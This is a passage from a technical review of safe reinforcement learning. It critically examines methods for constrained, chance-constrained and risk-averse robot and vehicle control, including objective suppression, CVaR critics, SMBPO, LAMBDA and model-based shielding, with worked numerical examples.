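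A variant of CR-MOPO treats safety as both a constraint and an objective. The objective keeps pushing the cost down after the policy is within the limit. This can create a safety margin that a constraint alone does not, so the algorithm switches back and forth at the boundary less often. On a simulated cheetah, this variant had lower costs and higher rewards than plain CR-MOPO.

*Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces CoMOGA, which turns the objectives into constraints instead. Each update must improve every objective by at least a set amount, according to a linear approximation, while keeping every cost within its limit. If the current policy breaks a limit, the update uses only the costs. With small modifications, CoMOGA provably converges to a safe Pareto-optimal policy in finite problems,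 provided that some policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit.

CoMOGA met the cost limits in all the walking and navigation tasks, while LP3 exceeded them in at least one. When Kim and colleagues replaced CoMOGA's handling of costs with multipliers, costs became unstable. They acknowledge that refusing any update that lowers an objective may confine the method to a narrow part of the Pareto front. Moving along the front requires such updates, because improving one objective there lowers another.

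Another recent method, *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, aims for fairness between objectives by maximising the return of the worst-performing one, subject to explicit constraints. The paper includes a convergence analysis and experiments on small tabular problems.

### Scaling down the reward where risk is high

An average limit can hide dangerous behaviour in rare situations. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, therefore require the estimated future cost to stay within the limit for every state and action the policy can reach. To approximate this, their method reduces the weight of the reward wherever safety critics predict harm. In the policy update, each action has the score

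$$e^{-\kappa\sum_i Q_{C_i}(s,a)}\,Q_R(s,a)-\sum_i w_i\,Q_{C_i}(s,a)^2$$

where $Q_R$ is the reward critic, $Q_{C_i}$ is the critic for risk $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly the reward fades as risk rises.

Suppose "fast" again has a reward value of 1 and now a risk of 0.3, while "slow" has a reward value of 0.5 and no risk, and the risk weight is 1. With $\kappa=1$, "fast" scores 0.65 and is the better choice. With $\kappa=3$ it scores 0.32, so the agent prefers "slow". The preference switches at a $\kappa$ of about 1.8. The designer therefore still has to find a large enough constant, and the permitted level of risk does not appear in the score. Zhou and colleagues derive the method from multipliers that vary by state, but they make several approximations and do not prove that the resulting policy meets the limit.

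The formula also assumes that reward values are positive. If the agent loses a point per step, both actions might have a reward value of −10. Suppression with $\kappa=3$ then raises the score of the action with a risk of 0.3 to about −4.2 and leaves the safe action at −10, so the dangerous action scores higher.

In the experiments, Zhou and colleagues combined suppression with Recovery RL, which hands control to a separate recovery policy when risk is high. A simulated four-legged robot had to reach a target without hitting obstacles or collapsing.

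| Method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.5 | 0.42 |
| With suppression, $\kappa=3$ | 1,215 | 4.4 | 0.43 |
| With suppression, $\kappa=1$ | 1,176 | 2.9 | 0.54 |

Most of the reduction in collisions came from Recovery RL. Weaker suppression led to fewer collisions than stronger suppression but more collapses, so raising $\kappa$ does not simply make the agent safer. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that $\kappa$ needs tuning.

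In a driving simulator, suppression reduced collisions from 0.24 to 0.08 and time out of lane by about 60% compared with Recovery RL alone. Task reward fell by a third, from 125 to 83, which Zhou and colleagues call a small loss. Each figure averages only three training runs. On proprietary driving data, a variant of the method improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% over Recovery RL, and the vehicles also travelled further. Zhou and colleagues then deployed it on a fleet of real vehicles and report that performance mirrored the simulation, but they give no collision figures for the road.

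## What does it mean to satisfy a constraint only probabilistically?

Model-free methods are often said to satisfy safety constraints only probabilistically. This can mean that the constraint limits an average, that it limits the probability of a violation, or that the guarantee itself holds only with some confidence. More than one can be true of the same method.

### An average, a probability or a level of confidence

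Methods that adjust a multiplier, such as RCPO, limit the average cost. With the usual Safety Gym limit of 25, a policy meets the limit if every episode has a cost of 25, or if one episode in ten has a cost of 250 and the rest have none. The limit prevents more than a tenth of episodes from having a cost of 250 or more, because those episodes alone would raise the average above 25. But it hardly restricts how often the cost exceeds 25. A policy with a cost of 26 in 96% of episodes and zero in the others has an average of 24.96.

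SQRL limits the probability of failure by rejecting actions that seem too likely to end in it, but discounting makes its estimate of that probability too low. Even if a per-episode limit is accurate, the risk accumulates over many episodes. If a robot fails with probability 0.001 in each episode and episodes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or 63%. To keep that chance to 5%, the designer would have to limit the failure probability to about 1 in 19,500 per episode.

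The undiscounted expected cost equals the failure probability if a failure costs 1, nothing else has a cost, and the first failure ends the episode, because each episode then costs either 0 or 1. Limiting the expected cost to 0.001 therefore limits the failure probability to 0.001. Discounting breaks this equality because it gives later failures less weight.

The bound for Conservative Safety Critics has a different qualification, since it holds only with high probability over the data the agent collects. Ordinary testing gives the same kind of confidence. If a finished policy runs for 3,000 independent episodes without a failure, an engineer can conclude with 95% confidence that the policy's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 episodes. The 95% measures the reliability of the test rather than the safety of the policy.

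The difference matters once the robot is in use. Suppose training produces a faultless policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise produces one that fails in every episode. Before training, the chance of failure in any given episode is again 0.001. But the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 episodes with the same policy is 0.1%, compared with 63% when episodes fail independently, and if any episode fails, all 1,000 do.

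*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses sampled trajectories to put lower and upper bounds on the probability that a trained policy violates its constraints, at a confidence level the user chooses. A wide gap between the bounds can mean that the agent has explored too little, so the method generates new starting states for further training from the region where the two bounds differ. Prashant and Easwaran assume that the sampled trajectories are representative of those in deployment, so the stated confidence accounts for sampling error but not for a change in the environment, such as a wet floor.

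One theorem can involve both kinds of probability. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) gives an algorithm for finite problems that, with probability at least $1-\zeta$, returns a policy whose chance of exceeding the cost limit is at most $\delta$. With $\zeta=0.05$ and $\delta=0.01$, up to 5% of runs may fail to produce an acceptable policy, and an acceptable policy may still exceed the limit in up to 1% of episodes. More data can reduce $\zeta$ but not $\delta$, which is part of the requirement.

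### Why a chance constraint is harder to optimise

Expected cost depends only on the occupancy measure, the share of time the agent spends taking each action in each state. Lu and Yi point out that a chance constraint depends on the whole trajectory instead. Suppose a robot comes to two patches in each episode and can cross or go round each one. Each crossing costs 1, and the episode breaks the limit if its total cost is more than 1.

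| How the robot decides | Average cost | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| One coin toss decides for both patches | 1 | 50% |
| A separate toss for each patch | 1 | 25% |
| One toss decides which single patch to cross | 1 | 0 |

The robot crosses each patch half the time in all three cases, so the occupancy measure is the same. The cases differ only in how often the costs occur together.

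The set of acceptable policies is also not convex. A policy that crosses only the first patch never breaks the limit, nor does one that crosses only the second, but a policy halfway between the two, which crosses each patch with probability 0.5, breaks it a quarter of the time. An algorithm that improves a policy in small steps may therefore have to pass through worse or unacceptable policies to reach a better acceptable one.

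### Optimising the safety of a whole episode

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a joint chance constraint, which requires the agent to stay safe for the whole episode with probability at least $1-\delta$. A strict enough limit on the average share of unsafe steps would also ensure this, but it would exclude some policies that the chance constraint allows. Chen and colleagues prove that this lowers the best achievable return by at most $\hat\lambda\,\delta\,T/(T+1)$, where $T$ is the last step of the episode and $\hat\lambda$ is the optimal multiplier for that limit. The loss is therefore small when the constraint is easy to satisfy. The same quantity bounds the duality gap of the chance-constrained problem, which can be nonzero, unlike the gap for an expected-cost constraint.

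To optimise the probability directly, the program needs its gradient with respect to the actor's weights $\varphi$:

$$\nabla_\varphi\Pr(\text{all safe})=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}G\;\nabla_\varphi\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the whole episode was safe and 0 otherwise. After a safe episode, the program raises the probability of every action the agent took. After an unsafe one, it learns nothing about safety, even if the agent behaved well for most of the episode.

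The actor-critic version replaces $G$ with the product of two factors. The first is 1 if the agent has been safe up to step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The second is an undiscounted safety critic's estimate of the probability that the agent will stay safe from then to the end. If the agent crashes at step 90, the program can still learn from the actions before the crash. Chen and colleagues prove that this product varies less than $G$ does, though they describe the resulting benefit for the gradient as an intuition.

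A multiplier weighs safety against reward. It falls by $\eta\delta$ after a safe episode and rises by $\eta(1-\delta)$ after an unsafe one. With $\delta=0.05$, one unsafe episode raises it as much as 19 safe ones lower it, so it holds steady when one episode in 20 is unsafe. The safety theorem guarantees that, in the long run, the policies the algorithm produces are safe with probability at least $1-\delta$ on average, but any one of them may fall short. The proof also assumes that the actor comes close to the best policy for each value of the multiplier, whereas in the experiments the actor makes only one update per value.

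In one test, a simulated lunar lander had to have a 95% probability of keeping its speed below 0.9 throughout each landing. Two other tests used the Safety Gym goal task. The table compares an agent without a constraint, one with a cumulative constraint, and the actor-critic version of the new method.

| Task | No constraint | Cumulative constraint | Whole-episode constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander: safety | 84.3% | 89.0% | 95.3% |
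| Simple robot: return / safety | 14.8 / 80.6% | 5.6 / 89.4% | 6.8 / 94.3% |
| Car: return / safety | 17.7 / 79.9% | 7.9 / 89.4% | 14.6 / 99.1% |

On the lander, the version that learns only from completely safe episodes reached 93.3%. The 95.3% comes from ten training runs with 200 test landings each, so sampling error alone is about half a percentage point and the true figure could be slightly below 95%. A policy that met the strict cumulative limit would have been safe in at least 95% of landings. The cumulative agent was safe in 89.0%, so it either had a looser limit or did not meet the strict one, and its result is not evidence against the strict version.

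The car's average safety scores probably include a few complete failures. With the cumulative constraint, the standard deviation of the safety score is 29.8 percentage points, almost exactly a third of the mean. An agent would produce these figures by scoring 0 in a tenth of trials and about 99% in the rest. The unconstrained car's figures are consistent with a score of 0 in a fifth of trials. If so, the new method's advantage came from avoiding these failures, not from making every policy a little safer.

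### What the humanoid and drone trials measured

Mestres and colleagues, who trained policies for a G1 humanoid and a Crazyflie drone, extended robust safe gradient flow-based reinforcement learning (RSGF-RL) to chance constraints. Each update, which uses no multiplier, takes the direction closest to the one that most improves reward, subject to a safety condition. If the policy is within the limit, the update may use up only part of the remaining slack, and if it is over the limit, the update must bring it back towards the limit.

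The guarantee involves two separate probabilities. The constraint permits violations in a fraction $\delta$ of episodes, set to 0.1 for the humanoid and 0.05 for the drone. Under the theorem, if the first policy is safe, then with probability at least $1-K\bar\delta$, none of the next $K$ policies violates the constraint by more than a small amount. That amount depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of sampled episodes. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, $\bar\delta$ must be 0.00005.

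The number of episodes required also grows with the number of weights in the policy, and the humanoid's walking policy has more than 40,000. With an error tolerance of 0.01 and gradient samples whose entries are at most 1, the formula requires about 18 billion episodes for each update. The experiments ran between 2,048 and 8,192 simulated robots in parallel. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that they did not meet this requirement, and that their guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

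They did not train on the chance constraint itself either, but on a cumulative cost, because the constraint's all-or-nothing signal tended to stall learning. Each unsafe step adds $1-\delta/(T+1)$ to this cost, and each safe step subtracts at most $\delta/(T+1)$. The humanoid makes 50 decisions per second in ten-second episodes, so an unsafe step adds 0.9998 and a safe one subtracts at most 0.0002. Safe steps can therefore offset at most one unsafe step in ten episodes.

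Without discounting, this cost limit ensures that at least 90% of episodes are safe. But training used $\gamma=0.99$, so late violations add little to the discounted cost. For 500-step episodes, the paper's formula for the discounted case multiplies the permitted failure probability by about 30. That raises the bound from 10% to 300%, which no longer restricts how often the agent can fail. For the drone, which makes 1,000 decisions per episode, the factor is about 2,300.

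The trials measured the share of simulated episodes with at least one violation during training, over five seeds. With RSGF-RL, the humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl with far fewer violations than with plain PPO. On the squatting task, RSGF-RL also had fewer violations than CPO or PPO with a multiplier. PPO with a constant penalty did about as well as RSGF-RL when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task. On the drone task, RSGF-RL kept violations low throughout training, while larger penalties made PPO unstable.

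On hardware, the drone avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. Mestres and colleagues don't report a violation rate for the physical robots, so the trials show that the policies transfer but not that they are safe in 90% or 95% of real episodes.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

A chance constraint restricts how often the cost exceeds the limit, but not by how much. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) accounts for the size of the cost by averaging it over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of episodes. For the policy that costs 250 in one episode out of ten and nothing otherwise, CVaR is 25 over all episodes, 50 over the worst half, 125 over the worst fifth and 250 over the worst tenth.

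Limiting CVaR also limits the probability of a violation. If the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at most 25, then no more than a tenth of all episodes can have a cost above 25. This holds for any distribution of costs.

An ordinary safety critic cannot estimate CVaR because it learns only the average future cost, whereas a distributional safety critic learns the whole distribution. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya, 2026) uses a network that takes a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1 and outputs the cost that a fraction $\tau$ of outcomes stay below. For $\tau=0.9$, training penalizes an underestimate nine times as much as an overestimate of the same size, so the output settles near the cost that one outcome in ten exceeds. Averaging the outputs for the highest values of $\tau$ gives an estimate of CVaR.

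SL-SAC adds this critic to soft actor-critic. The actor maximises estimated reward minus a multiplier times the critic's CVaR. The program adjusts the multiplier in the usual way, but it compares the limit with the CVaR of recent episode costs instead of their average. Suppose the limit is 25, and one of the last ten episodes cost 250 while the rest cost nothing. The average is 25, so a multiplier based on it would not change. The worst half of the episodes average 50, so a multiplier based on them would rise. The program uses measured costs to adjust the multiplier because a critic that underestimates the tail would keep the penalty too low.

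SL-SAC also trains several reward critics. To keep them different from one another, it adds random noise to their updates, a technique called Langevin dynamics. The same noise made the cost critic unstable, so SL-SAC trains the cost critic without it.

Estimates of rarer outcomes are less reliable. Keswani and colleagues prove that the error in CVaR, the average over the worst fraction $\epsilon$ of outcomes, is at most the critic's root-mean-square error divided by $\sqrt\epsilon$. If the critic's error is 5, the estimate could be wrong by up to about 16 for the worst tenth of outcomes and up to 50 for the worst hundredth.

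Another theorem concerns the probability of exceeding the limit when CVaR is within it. It assumes that the highest costs follow a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard family of curves for extreme values. A shape parameter $\nu$, which must be below 1, sets how slowly the tail dies away. The theorem states that

$$\Pr(\text{cost}>\beta)<(1-\epsilon)\,h(\nu)$$

where $\beta$ is the cost limit and $h$ is $e^{-1}$ for an exponential tail ($\nu=0$) and $(1-\nu)^{1/\nu}$ for heavier ones. The factor $1-\epsilon$ does not fit the paper's definition of $\epsilon$ as the worst share. For the worst tenth and an exponential tail, the formula gives 33%, which is weaker than the 10% that holds with no assumption at all. With $\epsilon$ as the factor it gives 3.7%, which is correct for such a tail.

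Even the corrected formula depends on the shape of the tail. In the example where one episode in ten has a cost of 250, the CVaR of the worst fifth is 125. The corrected formula for an exponential tail gives a 7.4% chance of a cost above 125, but the true chance is 10%.

Keswani and colleagues tested SL-SAC on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. Its average cost was within the limit on all ten tasks and was the lowest or tied for lowest on seven. Among the methods that met the limit, it had the highest return on four. On the Ant task, it had a return of 3,104 at a cost of 3.6, while soft actor-critic with an ordinary multiplier had a return of 1,707 at a cost of 13.7. On a circling task with a simple robot, SL-SAC had a return of 47, while a multiplier method had a return of 70 and a lower cost.

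These results are average costs, the measure CVaR is meant to improve on, so they do not show how bad the worst episodes were. The spread between training runs suggests that some policies were unsafe. On the Hopper task, the average cost was 12.5 with a reported spread of 23.4. That spread is too large for five runs with average costs between 0 and the limit of 25, so at least one run must have exceeded the limit. No method met the limit of 0.1 in a driving simulator with random traffic, although SL-SAC had the lowest average cost.

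### How hard is the problem when everything is known?

Computing a good policy can be hard even when the transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all known and nothing has to be learned. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) studies this case. Linear programming efficiently finds the best randomized policy under an expected-cost constraint, but with chance or almost-sure constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies them is NP-hard in general.

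Suppose a delivery robot has an energy allowance of 10 units and can do three jobs, which use 6, 5 and 5 units and earn 7, 5 and 5 points. If only its average energy use must stay within 10, it should always do the first job and do one of the others 80% of the time, for an average of 11 points. It can find this policy by taking jobs in order of points per unit of energy. If it must never exceed 10, the first job leaves too little energy for another, so it should do the two smaller jobs for 10 points. Choosing among many jobs under this strict limit is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard.

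McMahan's algorithm makes the problem manageable by allowing the agent to exceed the limit slightly. At each step, the agent divides its remaining allowance among the possible next states. For a chance constraint, the allowance is a probability of failure. Suppose a car is allowed a 5% probability of failure and will meet light traffic with probability 0.9 or heavy traffic with probability 0.1. It could accept no risk in light traffic and a 50% risk in heavy traffic, since $0.1\times0.5=0.05$. For an almost-sure constraint, every possible next state has to stay within the cost limit. The algorithm rounds the allowances to a grid so it has fewer combinations to check.

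The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that satisfies the original constraint. For a chance constraint with cost limit $d$, it satisfies

$$\Pr(C>d+\epsilon)\le\delta+\epsilon$$

With $\delta=0.01$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the permitted chance of a violation doubles. A designer can compensate by tightening both limits in advance, but then the policy only has to match the best policy that meets the tighter limits, and such a policy may not exist.

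The running time is polynomial in the problem's size but still enormous. For one constraint, costs between 0 and 1, 100 steps, 100 states, four actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, the worst-case formula gives about $4\times10^{29}$ operations if its unspecified constant is set to 1. A chance constraint takes even longer because the state must also include the cost so far.

The result covers mixtures of constraints. The lay summary of *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* describes a vehicle that must never run out of fuel, must limit its average emissions and must keep the risk of excessive wear low. But the number of constraints must stay fixed, because if it grows with the size of the problem, even finding a policy that nearly satisfies them all is NP-hard. Under smoothness conditions, McMahan extends the method to continuous states for expected-cost and almost-sure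 constraints, but not for chance constraints.

An agent that has to learn the transition probabilities also needs data, but Lu and Yi show that chance constraints increase the amount by less than their computational difficulty might suggest. The data needed to find a policy with a good return grow at the same rate as in an ordinary MDP. Certifying the policy's safety adds a term proportional to $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the margin by which the policy used for comparison stays below the permitted violation probability. This term is therefore 100 times as large for a margin of 0.001 as for a margin of 0.01. Their theorem assumes that a planner can solve the constrained problem once the data are collected, although solving it is NP-hard in general.

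## Why do stronger guarantees need a model or other prior knowledge?

An agent that learns only from its own experience finds out that an action is fatal by taking it. A method that promises few or no failures during learning must therefore use knowledge the agent has before it starts. This can be a model of the environment, but a policy known to be safe or a known limit on how quickly the effects of actions can change may also be enough.

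### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a long corridor that it knows to be safe. It also passes a door it has never gone through. In world A the door leads to a shortcut, and in world B to an open lift shaft. The two worlds are otherwise identical.

Until the robot goes through the door, its observations are the same in both worlds, so a given learning algorithm behaves the same way in both. Let $p$ be the probability that the robot ever goes through the door in world A. The probability is also $p$ in world B, where the first attempt destroys the robot, so a guarantee that the robot fails with probability at most $\delta$ in either world requires $p\le\delta$.

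With $\delta=0$, the robot never finds the shortcut, even in world A. With $\delta=0.01$, it finds the shortcut in at most one training run in a hundred. Accepting a small probability of failure over the whole of training therefore barely helps. A limit of 1% per episode is much weaker, because the robot can try the door in one episode out of a hundred. It soon learns which world it is in, but if it is in world B, it has to fall to find out.

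Bharadhwaj and colleagues write that an agent whose only safety information is a signal that a failure has happened must fail a few times in purely online training, so zero failures is impossible. More precisely, no algorithm with only this signal can guarantee zero failures and also learn to use every safe action, though an agent that stands still or is lucky may never fail. They add that earlier methods avoided the problem by assuming a safe default controller, a full list of unsafe states or a function for checking whether a state is safe. Other methods produced safe policies only once training had converged.

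Learning a model during training does not remove the difficulty. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) describes a conflict between learning an accurate model, which requires visiting states that may be unsafe, and avoiding every violation, which it says requires complete prior knowledge of the hazards. Avoiding every violation does not always require complete knowledge, because the robot can stay in the corridor and avoid the lift shaft without knowing it is there. It needs the extra knowledge only to use the door.

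An agent that survives its failures can at least avoid repeating them. Thomas and colleagues remark that safety is essentially trivial in a small deterministic problem where the agent can keep a table of values. With 100 states and four actions, an agent that never repeats a failed action in the same state fails at most 400 times. A robot with continuous position and speed almost never meets the same situation twice, so it has to apply what it learned to similar situations, which requires a further assumption about how similar they must be.

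### Worst-case predictions

Thomas and colleagues, who derived the sufficient penalty $C$ for a known deterministic world, also prove a result for an agent with an imperfect model. Their model $\hat T(s,a)$ outputs a set of possible next states. They call it calibrated if the set always contains the true one. The agent computes its values with a worst-case version of the Bellman target, which they name the Bellmin operator. For each action, the target is

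$$y=\tilde r+\gamma\min_{s'\in\hat T(s,a)}V(s')$$

where $\tilde r$ is the reward with the penalty included and $V(s')$ is the highest value of $Q$ among the actions available in $s'$. Repeated updates converge to a single function $\underline Q$. If the model is calibrated, $\underline Q$ never exceeds the true optimal value of the penalised task, because the minimum always includes the true next state.

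Their Theorem 3.1 has a condition that the agent can check in each state. If some action satisfies

$$\underline Q(s,a)\ge\frac{r_{\min}}{1-\gamma}$$

then the action with the highest $\underline Q$ is safe. As in their earlier lemma, the penalty keeps the true value of every unsafe action below the right-hand side, so an action whose worst-case value reaches it cannot be unsafe. The action with the highest worst-case value reaches it too.

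The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second and needs 25 metres to stop on a dry road. In this case, its model also allows for a wet road, where it would need 33 metres. If a pedestrian is 40 metres ahead, braking avoids a collision in every predicted case, so the condition holds. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, every action leads to a collision in the worst case. With a large enough penalty, no action then meets the condition, and the theorem guarantees nothing, even if the road is dry and braking would work.

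At the unopened door, a calibrated model must include the lift shaft among the possible outcomes unless prior knowledge rules it out. If the shaft is included, the door has a low worst-case value, so the robot stays in the corridor. The argument about the two worlds therefore still applies to the theorem, because the assumption of calibration contains the prior knowledge. Thomas and colleagues expect the predicted sets to be very large far from the observed states, where the condition may fail. They think the condition can plausibly hold for states in the replay buffer.

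### From the theorem to SMBPO

The practical algorithm is SMBPO (safe model-based policy optimization). It collects initial data with a random policy and then repeats four steps.

1. The agent runs its policy for an episode and stores the transitions.
2. The program refits an ensemble of neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state and reward.
3. It recalculates $C$ from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far.
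4. Starting from stored states, it simulates ten steps with the ensemble and trains a soft actor-critic on the results, with one real transition for every nine simulated ones.

The designer supplies a function that identifies failures, such as the robot falling, so the critic can learn from a simulated fall before the robot actually falls in that situation.

SMBPO's critic, however, learns from the average over the models rather than the worst case. Suppose four of five models predict that a fast step leads to a future worth 50, and the fifth predicts a fall with a one-time penalty of 10.6. The average is 37.9, so the agent prefers the fast step to a cautious one worth 30. Under the Bellmin operator, the fast step would be worth $-10.6$ and the agent would choose the cautious one. Thomas and colleagues report that averaging worked better, probably because the minimum was too conservative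 and harmed exploration. But Theorem 3.1 does not cover an agent that averages. Even with the minimum, a few predicted points would almost never include the exact next state of a robot that moves continuously, so the model would not be calibrated in the strict sense.

The SMBPO experiments used four simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. The one-legged Hopper, the four-legged Ant and the Humanoid fail by falling, and the two-legged cheetah fails if its head touches the ground. The baselines were Recovery RL, SQRL, RCPO, a Lagrangian method that adjusts a multiplier on risk, and the same model-based algorithm without a penalty. Each method had five training runs. The paper plots return against total violations but gives no table of values. SMBPO's returns were similar to or better than those of the model-free methods, with a fraction of their violations, though it still had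 some. Without the penalty, the model-based algorithm learned about as quickly but failed more often, so the model alone was not enough to match SMBPO's safety.

SMBPO also had a longer horizon than the model-free methods in the comparison. Thomas and colleagues tuned the discount for the safety critics on Recovery RL, trying only 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and used the chosen values for the other model-free methods. On the Hopper, the discount was 0.6 and the risk threshold was 0.3, so a fall that is inevitable in three steps scores $0.6^3=0.22$, which is below the threshold. On the other robots, the critics miss an inevitable failure from two to four steps away, while SMBPO simulates ten steps. Some of SMBPO's advantage may therefore come from its longer horizon, which a model-free critic with a higher discount might partly match.

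### Other kinds of prior knowledge

A designer without a model may still know something that distinguishes world A from world B or makes the difference between them less dangerous.

| What the designer supplies | What the agent can do with it | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A policy known to be safe | Fall back on it, or mix it with exploration | Exploration itself can still cause harm |
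| A safe place to practise | Fail where failure does little damage | The lessons may not carry over to the real task |
| The set of failure states | Penalise a predicted failure before experiencing it | The agent still has to find the irrecoverable states |
| A limit on how fast effects change | Judge an untried action from similar ones | The limit may not hold everywhere |

SQRL relies on a safe place to practise. Practice can also be made safer by a teacher who steps in. Thomas and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Matteo Turchetta and others that had no violations during training because a teacher intervened in dangerous states. This requires someone to know in advance which states are dangerous.

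A known limit on how quickly stopping distance grows with speed lets a car test higher speeds safely. Suppose the car has 30 metres of free road and has measured its stopping distance at 20 metres per second as 25 metres. The designer knows that each additional metre per second adds at most 4 metres. At 21 metres per second the car needs at most 29 metres, so it can test that speed safely. It measures 27.6 metres and can now go up to 21.6 metres per second. By repeating these steps, the car approaches the true maximum of 21.9 metres per second without exceeding it. Without the limit, the car could find out whether a slightly higher speed was safe only by trying it. If part of the road is icy, the limit is wrong and the guarantee fails.

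*Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022) describes a related method by Felix Berkenkamp and others. The method uses Gaussian processes, statistical models that attach a margin of error to each prediction, to keep the agent within a region from which its controller can return it to a stable state. According to the paper, this approach has worked for low-dimensional control problems.

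### Exploring from a safe policy

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* shows how a known safe policy can keep the expected cost within its limit throughout learning. The theory covers problems with finitely many states and actions. At the start of each episode, the program chooses at random between the safe policy and a new policy whose cost is uncertain. If the safe policy's expected cost is $c_0$, the limit is $d$, and the new policy's cost is at most $U$, the program picks the safe policy with probability

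$$\psi=\frac{U-d}{U-c_0}$$

whenever $U$ exceeds $d$. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the limit is 25 unsafe steps and the safe policy averages 5. At first the program knows nothing about the new policy, so $U=100$ and $\psi=0.79$. Even if the new policy is unsafe on every step, the expected cost is $0.79\times5+0.21\times100$, or 25. If later data show that the new policy's cost is at most 40, $\psi$ falls to 0.43. Once $U$ is 25 or less, the program no longer needs the safe policy.

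The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no training episode violates the constraint. A violation here means that the policy's expected cost exceeds the limit, and the proof counts the random choice between the two policies as part of the policy. So even when the guarantee holds, the robot's first episode in the example has a 21% chance of being entirely random, and every step of that episode could be unsafe. The method also requires $c_0$ to be strictly below $d$. Since costs cannot be negative, it does not apply when the limit is zero, as it is for an agent that must never fail.

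If the designer knows a safe policy but not its cost, the agent can measure the cost by running that policy first. With a margin of 20 below the limit, a million episodes of training and 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives about 3,600 episodes for the measurement. Every policy the agent runs still satisfies the constraint, because it runs only the safe policy until it has the estimate.

If a safe policy exists but the designer doesn't know one, the agent first has to find one in an estimation phase, during which its policies may exceed the limit. Afterwards every policy is safe, again with high probability. The total violation is bounded by a constant that does not grow with the length of later training, but this constant can be very large. With 100 states, four actions, 100 steps per episode and a best possible margin of 20, the formula gives an estimation phase of up to about ten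 billion episodes if its logarithmic factors and unspecified constants are set to 1.

### Pessimism about a learned model

LAMBDA, a method by As and colleagues, learns a Bayesian world model, which is a probability distribution over possible models of the environment. It draws several models from this distribution, simulates the current policy in each, and uses the highest estimated return to encourage exploration and the highest estimated cost to be cautious about safety. The policy update treats that cost as the true one and enforces the cost limit with an adjustable multiplier and a growing penalty.

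The method assumes that the true model is among those the program considers. Even if this is true, a sample of models may miss a hazard. If the distribution gives a hidden hazard a 10% probability, five sampled models will all omit it 59% of the time.

LAMBDA learned six Safety Gym tasks from camera images in one or two million steps, while the model-free methods in the comparison had 10 million or more. It was the only method whose final average cost met the limit of 25 on all six tasks, although on one it failed to learn to push a box to its goal. Its cost per step during training was similar to that of the model-free methods, so the model made training safer mainly by shortening it, which reduced the total number of unsafe steps. As and colleagues suggest that an agent that knew in advance which states are costly might learn to avoid them entirely in simulation. They leave open how to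 satisfy the constraints during learning as well as at the end.

### Shields with learned dynamics

A shield is a program that checks an agent's proposed actions and overrides unsafe ones. In classical shielding, the designer knows the dynamics relevant to safety and computes in advance which actions to allow, so the shield is correct by construction. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2024) replaces the known dynamics with a learned world model. Before each action, the shield simulates many possible futures under the current policy and estimates the probability of staying safe for the next $n$ steps. If the estimate is too low, a backup policy trained to minimise cost takes over.

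With the true dynamics, $\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ simulations are enough to estimate that probability to within $\epsilon$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For an error of 5 percentage points and 99% confidence, that is 1,060 simulations. With a learned model, their Theorem 2 requires four times as many, about 4,240, and also requires the model to be accurate in every state:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{true}\,\|\,\text{learned}\big)\le\frac{\epsilon^2}{2n^2}$$

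The theorem allows half of the permitted error for sampling and half for the model. If the permitted error is 5 percentage points, the model's half is 2.5 points. Model errors can add up over every step the agent looks ahead, so with 20 steps, the predicted probability of any event on the next step may be wrong by at most 0.125 points.

Running more simulations reduces the sampling error but does not correct errors in the model. Goodall and Belardinelli call the assumption that the model is accurate quite strong. They say it may hold only after the agent has explored the whole state space sufficiently, though accuracy in the states that matter for safety may be enough. However, a cautious agent has often avoided those states. Protection also depends on the backup policy, which has to learn to be safe too.

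The shielded agent was compared with an agent that used the same kind of world model and an adjustable multiplier. The shielded agent's policy also had a penalty for cost, because without one it kept proposing the unsafe route and the backup policy kept braking. The table gives averages over five training runs for the simplest version of the penalty.

| Safety Gym task | Training steps | Shield: return / violations | Multiplier: return / violations |
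|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, easier goal task | 1 million | 17.3 / 9,354 | 19.2 / 24,996 |
| Simple robot, harder goal task | 1.5 million | 10.6 / 29,720 | 15.8 / 52,157 |
| Car, easier goal task | 1 million | 8.9 / 11,423 | 11.2 / 28,639 |

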